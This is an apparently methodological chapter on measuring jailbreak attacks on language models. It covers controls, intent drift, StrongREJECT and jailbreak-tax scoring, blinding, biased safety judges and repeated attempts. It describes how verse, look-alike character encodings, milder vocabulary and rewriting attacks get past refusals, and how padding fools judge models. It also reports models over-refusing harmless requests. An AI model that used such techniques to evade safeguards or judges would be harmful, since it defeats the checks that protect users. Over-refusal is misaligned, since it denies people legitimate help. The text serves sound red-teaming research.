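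A jailbreak experiment can cross style with content in the same way, by applying the same transformation to harmless and harmful requests. In the cake example, where baking is the forbidden topic, the experimenter would add a plain request for knitting instructions and the same request written as a poem. The attack success rate doesn't apply to the knitting requests, which have no harmful answer, so the experiment needs an outcome that can be measured for both topics, such as the refusal rate.

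Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, ran this design with an attack that replaces letters with look-alike characters. The attack also wraps the request in a template that tells the model to expect an encoding. They therefore added a matched control, the template around ordinary text, and sent 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each form. These are the refusal rates for two of their four models:

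| Model | Requests | Plain | Template only | Encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful | 93% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless | 10% | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Harmful | 93% | 92% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Harmless | 11% | 12% | 33% |

Llama refused nearly every request, harmful or harmless, while Qwen still told most of them apart. A researcher who sent only the harmful requests would miss this difference and conclude that both models resist the attack well. The matched control separates the effect of the template from that of the changed characters. The template alone caused most of the decline in Llama's ability to tell the requests apart but had almost no effect on Qwen's, which declined because of the changed characters. Applying the same correction for the template to both models would have been wrong for at least one of them.

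Testing a style on harmless requests can also show whether it hides harm or just makes a model more willing to answer. *Which Words a Model Fears* found that adding a word for a style of writing, such as "poetic", to the end of a prompt reduced refusals on one small model. Compared with neutral words of the same length, ten such words cut refusals by 19 points on harmful requests and 30 points on harmless requests that the model usually refused. This looks more like the model becoming more willing to answer in general than failing to notice harm, although refusals may have had more room to fall on one set of requests than on the other.

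Factorial designs grow quickly, because each new feature with two versions doubles the number of arms. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which tests whether classic psychology experiments work on models, crosses two framings, two kinds of content and three personalities, for 12 combinations. Half of the prompts name the famous experiment, and the rest disguise it as a routine task. The content is also split evenly between the textbook material and invented material with the same structure. The persuasion study could have used a similar design, because its models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the user was trying to flatter them.

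### Matching too much

A control can also share too much with the attack, a problem epidemiologists call overmatching. For example, a study of smoking and early death will underestimate the harm of smoking if it compares smokers only with non-smokers whose lungs are equally damaged, because lung damage is one of the ways smoking kills.

If poems get past safeguards by replacing words that trigger refusals, a control with the same replacements removes the effect under study. The ornate prose about the cake would have this problem because it shares the poem's vocabulary. If it succeeded as often as the poem, the effect specific to verse would be zero, and a careless reader might conclude that poems are no threat.

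An attack may succeed because of its vocabulary, as the seven rhymes did. Golchin and Wetter raised the average attack success rate on one dataset from 3.86% to 87.54% by removing alarming language from the requests while keeping their intent, though the rewriting also changed the requests' setting.

An experimenter can avoid the problem by treating vocabulary as a second feature instead of matching it away. That requires four versions of each request, in prose and in verse, with the original words and with the milder ones. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

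| | Original words | Milder words |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 8% | 38% |
| Verse | 12% | 43% |

Going from the plain request to the usual kind of poem raises the ASR by 35 points. Verse adds 4 or 5 points, depending on the vocabulary, and the milder words add 30 or 31. An experimenter who used only the milder prose as a control would report an effect of 5 points, and one who used only the original prose would report 35. Both numbers are correct, but the first measures the effect of verse alone and the second measures the combined effect of verse and milder words.

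The control should share the poem's vocabulary if the experiment tests whether metre and rhyme confuse a model. If it tests whether poetic language gets past safeguards, the control should keep the original prompt's words, because the change of vocabulary is part of what makes the language poetic. The experimenter has to choose between these controls before seeing the results, since otherwise it would be easy to pick whichever one gives the preferred answer.

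Length is usually safer to match, because few people would claim that poems work by being long. But the text added to match length can itself affect compliance. In the persuasion study, the controls that added a stranger and a chemistry student around the request had compliance rates more than 20 points below the plain question. An experimenter who pads a control should therefore also run the unpadded version to measure the padding's effect.

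Matching vocabulary is difficult even when it is appropriate, because people are poor judges of which words affect a model. *Which Words a Model Fears* tested 24 words chosen to reduce refusals, including some that suggested education, fiction or professional work. No group of words clearly reduced refusals, and words about containment increased them. The ranking of alarming words also differed between models, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 between one model's ranking and those of the other seven. A control whose words are neutral for one model may therefore be a poor match for another.

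## Is the rewritten prompt still the same request, and is the answer still harmful?

Changing a prompt's words can also change what it asks for, which is called intent drift. Suppose the base prompt in the cake example asks for a recipe with quantities, oven temperature and baking time. A rewriting model turns this into a poem whose last line asks how the layers come together, and the target model replies with two paragraphs about sponge and cream. The target model has complied, but with a milder request, and nobody could bake a cake from its answer.

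Drift mixes two questions: whether the model will answer a given request in verse, and which request the verse makes. If d is the share of poems that have drifted, then

α(τ) = (1 − d) × α(faithful poems) + d × α(drifted poems).

Suppose 30 of 100 poems have drifted, and the model complies with 20 of the 70 faithful poems and 27 of the 30 drifted ones. A judge who counts any compliance reports an ASR of 47%. A judge who compares each answer with the base prompt reports 20%, because the mild answers to the drifted poems don't deliver what the base prompt asked for. The rate among the faithful poems alone is 29%, so drift can raise or lower the ASR depending on the judge, as with softened paraphrases.

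Rewriting a prompt can also make the request more specific or more dangerous. Bisconti and colleagues guarded against this by telling the rewriting model not to enrich the harmful content.

### Ways to check for drift

The coarsest check is whether the rewritten prompt still belongs to the same category of harm. Bisconti and colleagues applied it to their machine-written poems and discarded fewer than 1%, but concede that verse inevitably brings "minor semantic drift". Their 1,200 base prompts fall evenly into twelve categories, so a poem could turn into any of the 99 other requests in its category and still pass. The check would catch a weapons request that became a request about fraud, but it would miss a recipe that became a description of sponge cake.

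Galisai and colleagues also tried to keep the goal and the hazard label fixed, but the main text of their paper does not describe a separate check that the rewriting succeeded.

Human raters can catch finer changes if asked the right question. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, studied attacks that replaced words with supposed synonyms until a text classifier changed its label, for example from a positive film review to a negative one. Earlier studies had often asked people how similar the two versions were, but two sentences can look similar even when a single changed word gives them different meanings. Morris and colleagues instead asked raters whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed 4 as the pass mark.

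Two leading attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70. In one review, "riveting" became "baffling" and a "romantic ride" became a "sappy motorbike". The classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, and both predictions were arguably correct.

It is harder to judge whether a poem makes the same request as its base prompt than whether a film review keeps its meaning after a few words are swapped. A rater who sees the poem beside its base prompt may read the prompt's meaning into imagery that wouldn't otherwise suggest it.

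Similarity scores take less work than human review. A program converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how closely the two lists match. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose minimum scores of 0.9 for a swapped word and 0.98 for a sentence. These thresholds suit small edits. A poem that keeps the meaning of its base prompt would probably fail because the two share so few words. A long prompt might pass even if one crucial word had changed.

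When Morris and colleagues applied these thresholds and a grammar check to one of the attacks, its success rate on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Removing the grammar check raised the rate by less than 2 points, so the requirement to preserve meaning caused nearly all of the fall. The thresholds may have blocked some faithful rewrites, so some of the lost successes may not have come from drift.

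They also re-examined a published comparison in which this attack had seemed to beat an older one. Under identical constraints, the older attack's search method was slightly more successful. The newer attack had looked better because it was allowed to change the meaning of the text more. A jailbreak can likewise look more effective than others if its rewrites are allowed to stray further from the original request.

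*LatentBreak* (2025) uses a language model as the rater. The model compares the original and rewritten prompts and decides whether the rewrite keeps the core intent. It is told to fail a rewrite for drift only when the goals or topics clearly differ, a lenient standard that the drifted cake poem could well meet.

*Jailbreak-R1* (2025) adds a useful step in which the checking model infers the rewritten prompt's goal before deciding whether that goal includes the original one. The main nouns and actions must remain, but background details may change or disappear. A request that still mentioned making a layer cake could pass even if it omitted the quantities and the oven temperature.

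The checking model sees the base prompt in both cases, so it knows what to look for. A stricter test would give a reader only the poem, ask for the request in plain words, and have someone else compare the result with the base prompt. The reader could instead pick the base prompt from a list of similar requests, such as a recipe for a layer cake, a description of one and a history of them. Either test can also fail, because the reader may be better or worse at interpreting verse than the target model.

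### Non-refusal as a surrogate outcome

Even if the rewritten prompt still makes the same request, a model can stop refusing without giving a harmful answer. Yet in many jailbreak papers, any answer that isn't a refusal counts as a success.

Medical researchers call this kind of measurement a surrogate endpoint. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) define it in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* as a substitute for a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions or survives. For example, a cancer trial may measure whether tumours shrink because measuring whether patients live longer would take more time. Between 20% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition.

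Some surrogates are well established, such as blood pressure for cardiovascular disease, but others mislead. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* gives the example of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that lowered blood glucose but later came off the European market over concerns that it raised the risk of heart problems. The same paper cites an analysis of 626 trials in which 17% used a surrogate as the main outcome, and only a third of those discussed whether the surrogate was valid.

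Surrogates may also make treatments look more effective. According to *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials*, an earlier review of 324 cardiovascular trials found positive results more often when the main outcome was a surrogate. The trials also differed in other ways, so the choice of outcome may not explain the whole difference.

Someone worried about misuse needs to know whether the answer helps a person do harm. A refusal gives no such help, so non-refusal is necessary for harm but not sufficient. Transforming the prompt can also make non-refusal a less reliable sign of harm, because a model that can't understand a scrambled request may neither refuse nor say anything useful. But for a researcher who only wants to know whether verse stops safety training from producing refusals, the refusal rate is the right outcome, not a surrogate.

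The poetry study's test for an unsafe answer was stricter than non-refusal, but it didn't measure usefulness alone. Judges labelled an answer unsafe if it contained harmful instructions or technical details, but also if it showed "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request". One of the study's examples of a safe answer discusses the process in a poem only in general terms, so a vague answer could be labelled safe. The labels alone don't show how many of the successful poems drew an answer that anyone could use.

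### StrongREJECT

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, began with a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. When they tried to reproduce this, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They responded with StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden requests and a method for scoring the answers. A judge model decides whether the target refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

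score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A cake recipe that sounds authoritative but omits the oven temperature might get 3 for specificity and 5 for convincingness. These become 0.5 and 1, for a score of 0.75. A refusal scores 0, as does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing.

Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT and other automated scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 answers. Searching the answers for typical refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.484 on average, nearly half the scale, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.012. The phrase search also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking. These errors arise because the search checks whether the model refused, not whether its answer was harmful.

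Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks were making models less capable, and ran two experiments to measure this effect separately from refusals. They sent jailbroken requests to Dolphin, a model without safety training that would answer even without a jailbreak. They also applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce worse answers.

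An answer can be specific and convincing but still wrong. A judge who has never baked might give full marks to a recipe whose oven temperature would burn the cake.

### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić and colleagues avoided that problem with the maths questions that they had made models refuse, since each has one right answer. They call a model's loss of accuracy under a jailbreak the jailbreak tax:

tax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil

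BaseUtil is the model's accuracy before it was made to refuse, and JailUtil is its accuracy on the questions it answered under the jailbreak. The jailbreak tax is the share of BaseUtil that is lost. LLaMA 3.1 70B originally got 93.9% of the school maths questions right. Under PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt until it works, the tax was 91%, which implies that only about 8% of the answers were right. Filling the prompt with examples of answered questions had almost no effect on accuracy.

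Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between a jailbreak's success rate and its tax, whereas Souly and colleagues found that more successful jailbreaks tended to do more damage. The two papers tested different sets of attacks, and either pattern could depend on which attacks were chosen. Both imply that an ASR based on non-refusal can't show which attack gives more useful answers.

The jailbreak tax can include intent drift. If PAIR drops a number from a maths problem, the model will answer wrongly however well it reasons. To guard against this, Nikolić and colleagues added a version of PAIR that had to leave the question unchanged and change only the text around it.

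The formula also compares accuracies on different sets of questions, because BaseUtil covers all of them and JailUtil covers only those the model answered. If a jailbreak works mainly on easy questions, its tax will look too small. Measuring both accuracies on the same questions would fix this.

The tax was about as high for the 405-billion-parameter LLaMA model as for the smaller ones. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless biology questions and found that, among newer models, the more capable ones lost less accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost only 7.7%. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least.

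Much of the difference between models came from how well they could decode text. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks use a cipher, and Opus 4.5 could read some ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The strongest attack in the set leaves the question unchanged, and it reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model less useful. They tested only Claude models, and most of their jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current safeguards.

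These results don't settle how large the tax is for poems. None of the 28 jailbreaks needs a language model to rewrite the question. Each puts the question, plain or encoded, into a fixed template, so a capable enough model can recover all of it. Turning a request into verse is a rewriting attack, as is PAIR, which had the highest tax in the earlier study. If a rewriting model leaves out a detail, no target model can recover it.

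### Harmless questions as a control

Harmless requests such as the knitting ones can show whether a transformation makes a model refuse more or less. To find out whether it also makes the answers worse, the experimenter needs harmless questions with known answers, in both plain and transformed form. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, show how much these can add. Their main transformation replaces each letter according to a fixed rule that anyone can reverse, so it loses no information. Most models can't read such text at first, so the researchers trained them on it or put examples in the prompt. These are some of the results for the models they trained, and for one of them before training:

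| Model | Maths, plain | Maths, transformed | Harmful answers, plain | Harmful answers, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, before training | 85.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.0% | 88.0% | 13.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.3% | 64.3% | 3.7% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.0% | 4.7% | 3.7% | 67.0% |

Before training, GPT-4.1 mini couldn't use the transformed text at all, as the maths column shows, so its lack of harmful answers to the transformed requests is not evidence of resistance. After training, it could use the text, and 74.3% of the harmful requests succeeded. Llama and Qwen have nearly the same ASR, but Qwen could do hardly any of the transformed maths problems. It did much better on transformed general-knowledge and science questions, so it could evidently read the text. Its ASR may therefore overstate how much it would help with a harmful task that takes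 several steps of reasoning.

The training data included some transformed harmful examples, which probably contributed to the rise in harmful answers. Li and colleagues report that a gap can appear without such examples. When Gemini 3 Flash learned the rule from examples in its prompt, its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0%, while its score on each of the three harmless tests fell by at most 7.3 percentage points.

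For the poetry experiment, the same rewriting model could turn arithmetic problems into verse under the same instructions. One problem might ask how many balls of wool four scarves need at three balls each. If the target model answers 12 as often from the poems as from the prose, it has little trouble with verse. If its accuracy falls, the experimenter can ask people to solve the poems. The rewriting has probably lost something from any problem that people can't solve either, while errors that only the model makes suggest it has trouble with verse. Running this test on Claude Haiku 4.5 could also show whether such trouble explains its low ASR on the jailbreak poems.

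These harmless arms can't replace a drift check on the harmful prompts, because a safety-trained rewriting model may soften a request for a weapon, while a question about wool contains nothing harmful to soften.

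## Who can be blinded, and does blinding matter?

A person who checks a poem for drift, or an answer for harm, can usually tell which arm the text came from. If they expect verse to work, that knowledge may sway their borderline decisions. People who assess patients in clinical trials can be biased in the same way. Researchers have measured the effect of this bias in two ways, and the results conflict.

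### The clinical evidence

The direct way to test whether blinding matters is to have two people assess the same patients, one who knows which treatment each patient got and one who doesn't. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, reviewed trials that had done this for subjective yes-or-no outcomes. The odds of improving are the chance of improving divided by the chance of not improving, and the odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other. On average, assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated the odds ratio by 36%.

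Yet the two kinds of assessor usually agreed. The exaggeration came from misclassifying a median of only 3% of the patients in each trial. For example, suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and a blinded assessor finds that 30 treated patients and 20 control patients improved. The odds ratio is 1.7. An unblinded assessor who counts three more treated patients and three fewer control patients as improved agrees with the blinded one on 97% of patients, but gets an odds ratio of 2.4. Similarly, a jailbreak judge that agreed with experts on 97% of answers could turn a 10-percentage-point effect into a 16-point one if every error favoured the hypothesis.

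The same team found that unblinded assessors also exaggerated effects by 68% on rating scales and by 27% when the outcome was the time until some event, according to *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues, 2021). But *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reports that in trials comparing a new oral form of a drug with the standard intravenous one, unblinded assessors seemed to favour the standard form. Perhaps they expected it to be stronger, although the result was also compatible with no bias.

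The indirect way is to compare trials that blinded their assessors with similar trials that didn't. Page and colleagues pooled four such studies. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger one, known as MetaBLIND, with 1,153 trials. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviews 47 studies of both kinds and rates the certainty of each finding.

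These are their estimates for unblinded assessors, with 95% intervals. Each is a ratio of odds ratios, and a ratio below 1 means treatments looked better when assessors weren't blinded.

| Review | Comparison | Ratio of odds ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Within trials, subjective outcomes | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Page and colleagues | Between trials, all outcomes | 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13) |
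| Moustgaard and colleagues | Between trials, subjective outcomes | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Within trials | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92), moderate certainty |
| Pitre and colleagues | Between trials | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96), low certainty |
| Pitre and colleagues | Between trials, adjusted for other differences | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22), very low certainty |

MetaBLIND makes the easy explanation from 2016 for the conflicting results much less convincing. That explanation was that the comparisons between trials mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones, such as laboratory measurements, which leave an assessor little room for bias. MetaBLIND looked at subjective outcomes separately and still found no average difference, and the bias did not clearly grow as outcomes became more subjective.

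The type of comparison may explain more, because trials that blind their assessors also differ from other trials in other ways. In MetaBLIND, for example, they had three times the odds of properly concealing which group the next patient would join. Moustgaard and colleagues argue that such differences should make a lack of blinding look more harmful. But for many papers they had to infer whether the assessors were blinded, and mistakes would tend to hide a real difference. They still recommend blinding as a safeguard.

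The adjusted estimate in the last row adds little, because it almost certainly uses the same evidence as MetaBLIND's analysis of assessors. It comes from a single study with the same number of trials, 397.

The comparisons within trials deserve more weight here because both assessors see the same cases. Jailbreak researchers can easily do something similar by having a judge label the same answers twice, once with the arm visible and once with it hidden, to measure the judge's bias directly.

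### Writers, targets, judges and analysts

Monaghan and colleagues count as many as eleven groups of people who could be blinded in a clinical trial, and they consider it worthwhile to blind some even when others cannot be blinded. A prompt experiment has four main parties.

A prompt writer knows when they are writing verse, just as a surgeon usually knows which operation they are performing. But Monaghan and colleagues describe a trial of heat treatment for back pain in which surgeons inserted a catheter into every patient, and a technician then applied heat to only some of them. Because the surgeons didn't know who would receive heat, they couldn't take more care with those patients. A prompt writer who knows the hypothesis may take more care with the poems than with the ornate prose that serves as their control. To reduce this risk, the experimenter can ask the same writer for both without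 saying which should work better, and withhold the target models' answers from the writer until all the prompts are final.

Even when a language model writes the prompts, the person who writes its instructions may have a stake in the result. Someone who doesn't know the hypothesis could check that the instructions ask for as much effort on the control prompts as on the poems.

The target model receives prompts from only one arm in each conversation, but it may still recognise an attack or a safety test. If it refuses a poem because the poem looks like a jailbreak, it would presumably refuse a real attacker's poem too, so hiding the attack would remove part of the effect under study. But if it refuses because it recognises a test, the result may not apply to real use.

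The comparison between arms can also be biased if the target model recognises that it is being tested. A model may have seen a well-known benchmark's prompts during training but not the new poems made from them. If it refuses the familiar prompts more often for that reason, the estimate of the total effect will be too large. Writing new base prompts would reduce this risk. If the model shows its reasoning, the experimenter can also count how often it mentions a test in each arm, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The experimenter can therefore only partly blind the target model.

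Judges are easier to blind, particularly if they have no other role. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, examined 125 trials in which some participants or staff knew the treatments and someone had to assess the outcome. Only 26% reported blinding the assessors. The figure was 71% when the assessors had no other involvement with the patients, 24% when they were the patients' doctors or carers, and 5% when the patients assessed themselves.

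The poetry study didn't separate these roles. All three models that judged the answers were also among the 25 targets, and one of them had also written the verse. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that models favour their own output, so these judges may have been lenient towards their own answers. Such leniency can't have had much direct effect on the average, because even a shift of 20 percentage points in the ASR of all three models would have moved the average over 25 models by only 2.4 points. It could matter a lot when comparing one of those three models with the others.

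The analyst decides what to do with empty answers, split verdicts and prompts that the rewriting model refused to transform, and each choice can favour the hypothesis. Replacing the arms' names with codes hides little when one arm has an ASR of 8% and the other 43%, because the analyst can guess which is which. It is safer to assign answers to arms at random while writing the analysis, and restore the true assignment only after settling every rule.

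Clinical research offers no estimate of the effect of blinding analysts. Page and colleagues found one study that recorded whether analysts were blinded, but too few of its trials could be compared. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials*, which covers oral health, also had too few comparable trials. Still, jailbreak researchers can blind analysts with very little effort by scrambling the condition labels.

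### A change of style can mislead a judge

Hiding the arm's name from a judge isn't enough if the style of the answer affects the verdict. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested this with 100 answers, half of them harmful, by having a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People who hadn't seen the original labels then labelled the rewritten answers. Their labels matched the originals in at least 99% of cases, so the rewriting had barely changed which answers were harmful.

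Four widely used judge models were less consistent. The table shows their results for the original answers before the arrow and for the same answers rewritten as stories after it. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Judge | Harmful answers missed | Safe answers wrongly flagged | All answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 55% → 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 30% → 17% |
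| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 55% → 47% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 54% → 58% |

The true share of harmful answers was 50% throughout. If a transformation led a target model to answer in the form of a story, the ASR measured with the HarmBench judge would fall by 16 points even though the true rate hadn't changed. With LLaMA Guard it would rise by 4 points, which is only four answers. Three of these four judges would understate an attack's success when the answers are story-like, so we can't assume that an unusual style always inflates it.

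Extra text can have an even larger effect. When Eiras and colleagues added a long harmless passage to the end of each answer, WildGuard, which had been the most accurate judge, missed every harmful answer. This was a deliberate attack on the judge, but a jailbreak that happens to make a model surround harmful instructions with harmless text might have a similar effect.

### How judges perform under attack

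*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much larger test, with answers from real attacks. The researchers tried 100 harmful requests from HarmBench on four open models, both directly and with four kinds of attack. One judge, a version of StrongREJECT, screened the answers. People then labelled 6,642 of the answers it had flagged as harmful, and the researchers compared those labels with the verdicts of four other judges.

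On a set split evenly between harmful and harmless answers, the judges were often close to 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the answers. The HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of those from the larger Gemma 27B. Adjusting the score at which a judge flagged an answer didn't solve the problem, because harmful answers often scored no higher than harmless ones.

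These figures don't mean that judges are no better than chance in general. Because people labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, the test left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The harmless answers that remained had already misled one judge, and the others may tend to make the same mistakes. The results still matter to anyone who counts flagged answers as successes. People apparently rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers as harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the other way round, but its description of the ratings fits the counts.)

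A judge's precision is the share of the answers it flags that really are harmful. In one comparison, an attack called best-of-N had the highest ASR, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision for that attack. Best-of-N tries many randomly altered copies of a prompt, which gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake.

Adding judges is a weaker safeguard than it seems. For some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. One judge's accuracy fell to 17% on answers that the other three had all misjudged. A panel of three judges, like the one in the poetry study, can therefore all be wrong about the same answers.

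Chouldechova and colleagues describe one way an attack can fool a judge without producing anything harmful. Some jailbreaks append gibberish to a request, which may lead a model to write a confused answer that the judge counts as a success. The target model can also cause errors in judging. An earlier study found that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of answering safely, which the study's judges often mistook for harm. They rarely made this mistake with other models.

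### From judge error to a false effect

The earlier formula for judge error adds up the harmful answers that the judge catches (a fraction TPR of the true share α) and the safe answers that it wrongly flags (a fraction FPR of the rest):

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose that 10% of answers are truly harmful whether the request is in prose or verse, and the judge catches 90% of them in both arms. It wrongly flags 5% of the safe answers to prose but 20% of the safe answers to verse. For 1,000 requests in each arm, the result would be:

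| | Harmful answers caught | Safe answers wrongly flagged | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 13.5% |
| Verse | 90 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 27.0% |

Verse appears to double the ASR, although it has no effect on how often the model gives a harmful answer.

The false effect arises because the judge's error rates differ between the arms. If TPR and FPR were the same in both, then

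ASR(verse) − ASR(prose) = (TPR − FPR) × [α(verse) − α(prose)],

so a judge that was better than chance could make a real effect look smaller but couldn't create one.

A judge can be equally accurate in both arms and still bias the comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of each system's answers are harmful and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% for the first system, against 90% and 30% for the second, so the judge misses more harm in the first and raises more false alarms in the second. Readers therefore can't check for this bias if a paper reports only the judge's accuracy.

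### Correcting the rates

If the experimenter knows a judge's TPR and FPR in each arm, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (13.5 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 10% for the prose and (27 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 10% for the verse, so the false effect disappears.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. Suppose the experimenter estimates the FPR for verse by having people check 100 safe answers, of which the judge flagged 20. The true FPR could plausibly be from about 12% to 28%. At 12%, the corrected rate for verse would be 19%, and at 28% it would be slightly below zero, which is impossible. A hundred checked answers are therefore too few to tell whether verse has no effect or nearly doubles the harm. As the judge gets closer to chance, TPR − FPR approaches zero, and small errors in the estimated error rates produce enormous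 errors in the corrected rate. At exactly chance, the ASR carries no information about α, so the only remedy is a better judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, which requires less work because people need to check only flagged answers. In the example, precision is 67% for prose and 33% for verse, so both ASRs become 9%. This correction removes the false effect but leaves out the harmful answers that the judge missed. If the judge misses more of them in one arm, as three of the four judges did with stories, the corrected rates will still be biased.

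Researchers can avoid this problem by having people check random samples of both flagged and unflagged answers. The true rate is the ASR times the harmful share of flagged answers, plus (1 − ASR) times the harmful share of unflagged answers. For verse in the example, that is 27% × 33% + 73% × 1.4%, which again comes to 10%.

The formula can also show how inaccurate a judge would have to be to explain a published result. If the judges in the poetry study caught 90% of the harmful answers in both arms and never wrongly flagged an answer to a plain prompt, they would have had to flag about 38% of the safe answers to poems to produce the reported rise from 8.08% to 43.07% with no true effect of verse. The judge that Maple and colleagues checked made mistakes at about that rate, but on answers that were probably unusually hard to judge, and in the poetry study the mistakes would have to occur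 only with the poems. Judge error is therefore unlikely to explain the whole 35-point rise. It could easily explain the average rise of 3 points for Anthropic's models, which would need an FPR only about 3 points higher for poems than for prose.

### A blinded procedure for judging answers

Surgical trials can hide which operation a patient had from the staff who assess the results by giving every patient the same dressing, large enough to cover any possible incision. Jailbreak experiments can similarly put every answer into the same style before judging it. For example, a separate model could rewrite all the answers from every arm, including refusals, as plain bulleted lists. In Eiras and colleagues' test, all four judges were slightly more accurate on lists than on the original answers.

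Monaghan and colleagues say that any method of blinding must conceal the treatment and must not make the outcome harder to assess. Restyling could fail the second condition. If a poem about a cake mentions "a gentle heat" and the restyling model changes this to 180 degrees, it has supplied an instruction that the target model never gave. It might also soften a dangerous answer or refuse to rewrite it. Its instructions should therefore require it to preserve gaps, mistakes and vague wording. People should label a sample of answers before and after restyling, and if the labels change more often in one arm than in another, the restyling has introduced a bias.

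The judge should then see the base prompt and the restyled answer, but not the poem. The experimenter removes remarks such as "what a lovely verse" from the answers, numbers them randomly and mixes the arms together. The judge should be a model that was neither a target nor a prompt writer, and its instructions shouldn't mention the hypothesis. The same precautions apply to the people who check the judge's verdicts, and they should give their own verdicts before seeing the judge's.

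An experimenter can test whether the arm is hidden by asking someone to guess it from the restyled answers. Clinical researchers have asked patients to guess their treatment, but Monaghan and colleagues explain that the guesses are hard to interpret. A patient who feels better may guess that they got the real drug, even if nothing else gave it away. Similarly, if poems produce more harmful answers, a guesser could do better than chance by assigning every harmful answer to the poetry arm. Using only refusals reduces this problem. If people can still tell which refusals came from poems, some trace of the style has survived the restyling.

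Restyling won't make a judge equally accurate in every arm, because the answers may also differ in content. A model that only partly understands a poem may write a vague answer that is hard to classify in any format. The experimenter still needs to have people check both flagged and unflagged answers in each arm, and to report the judge's TPR and FPR by arm. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend doing the same for each target model. With 25 models and two arms, that would be 50 sets of checks, so a large study may have to test fewer models or limit its claims about individual ones.

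## How do repeated attempts and selection inflate the measured effect?

Even with a perfect judge, an attack that gets more tries than its control has an unfair advantage. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a request with probability p on each try, regardless of its earlier answers. The chance of k safe answers in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

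Now take a rewriting that does nothing. The plain request succeeds 5% of the time, and so does every rewritten version. An experimenter sends the plain request once and eleven rewritten versions once each, and counts the attack as a success if any version works. The plain arm has an ASR of 5%, and the attack has an ASR of 1 − 0.95^11 = 43%. The whole 38-point difference comes from the counting rule, which is probably also the rule behind the headline table in Panda and Rai's study of eleven styles. (The poems in the poetry study happened to reach 43% too, but each got only one try.)

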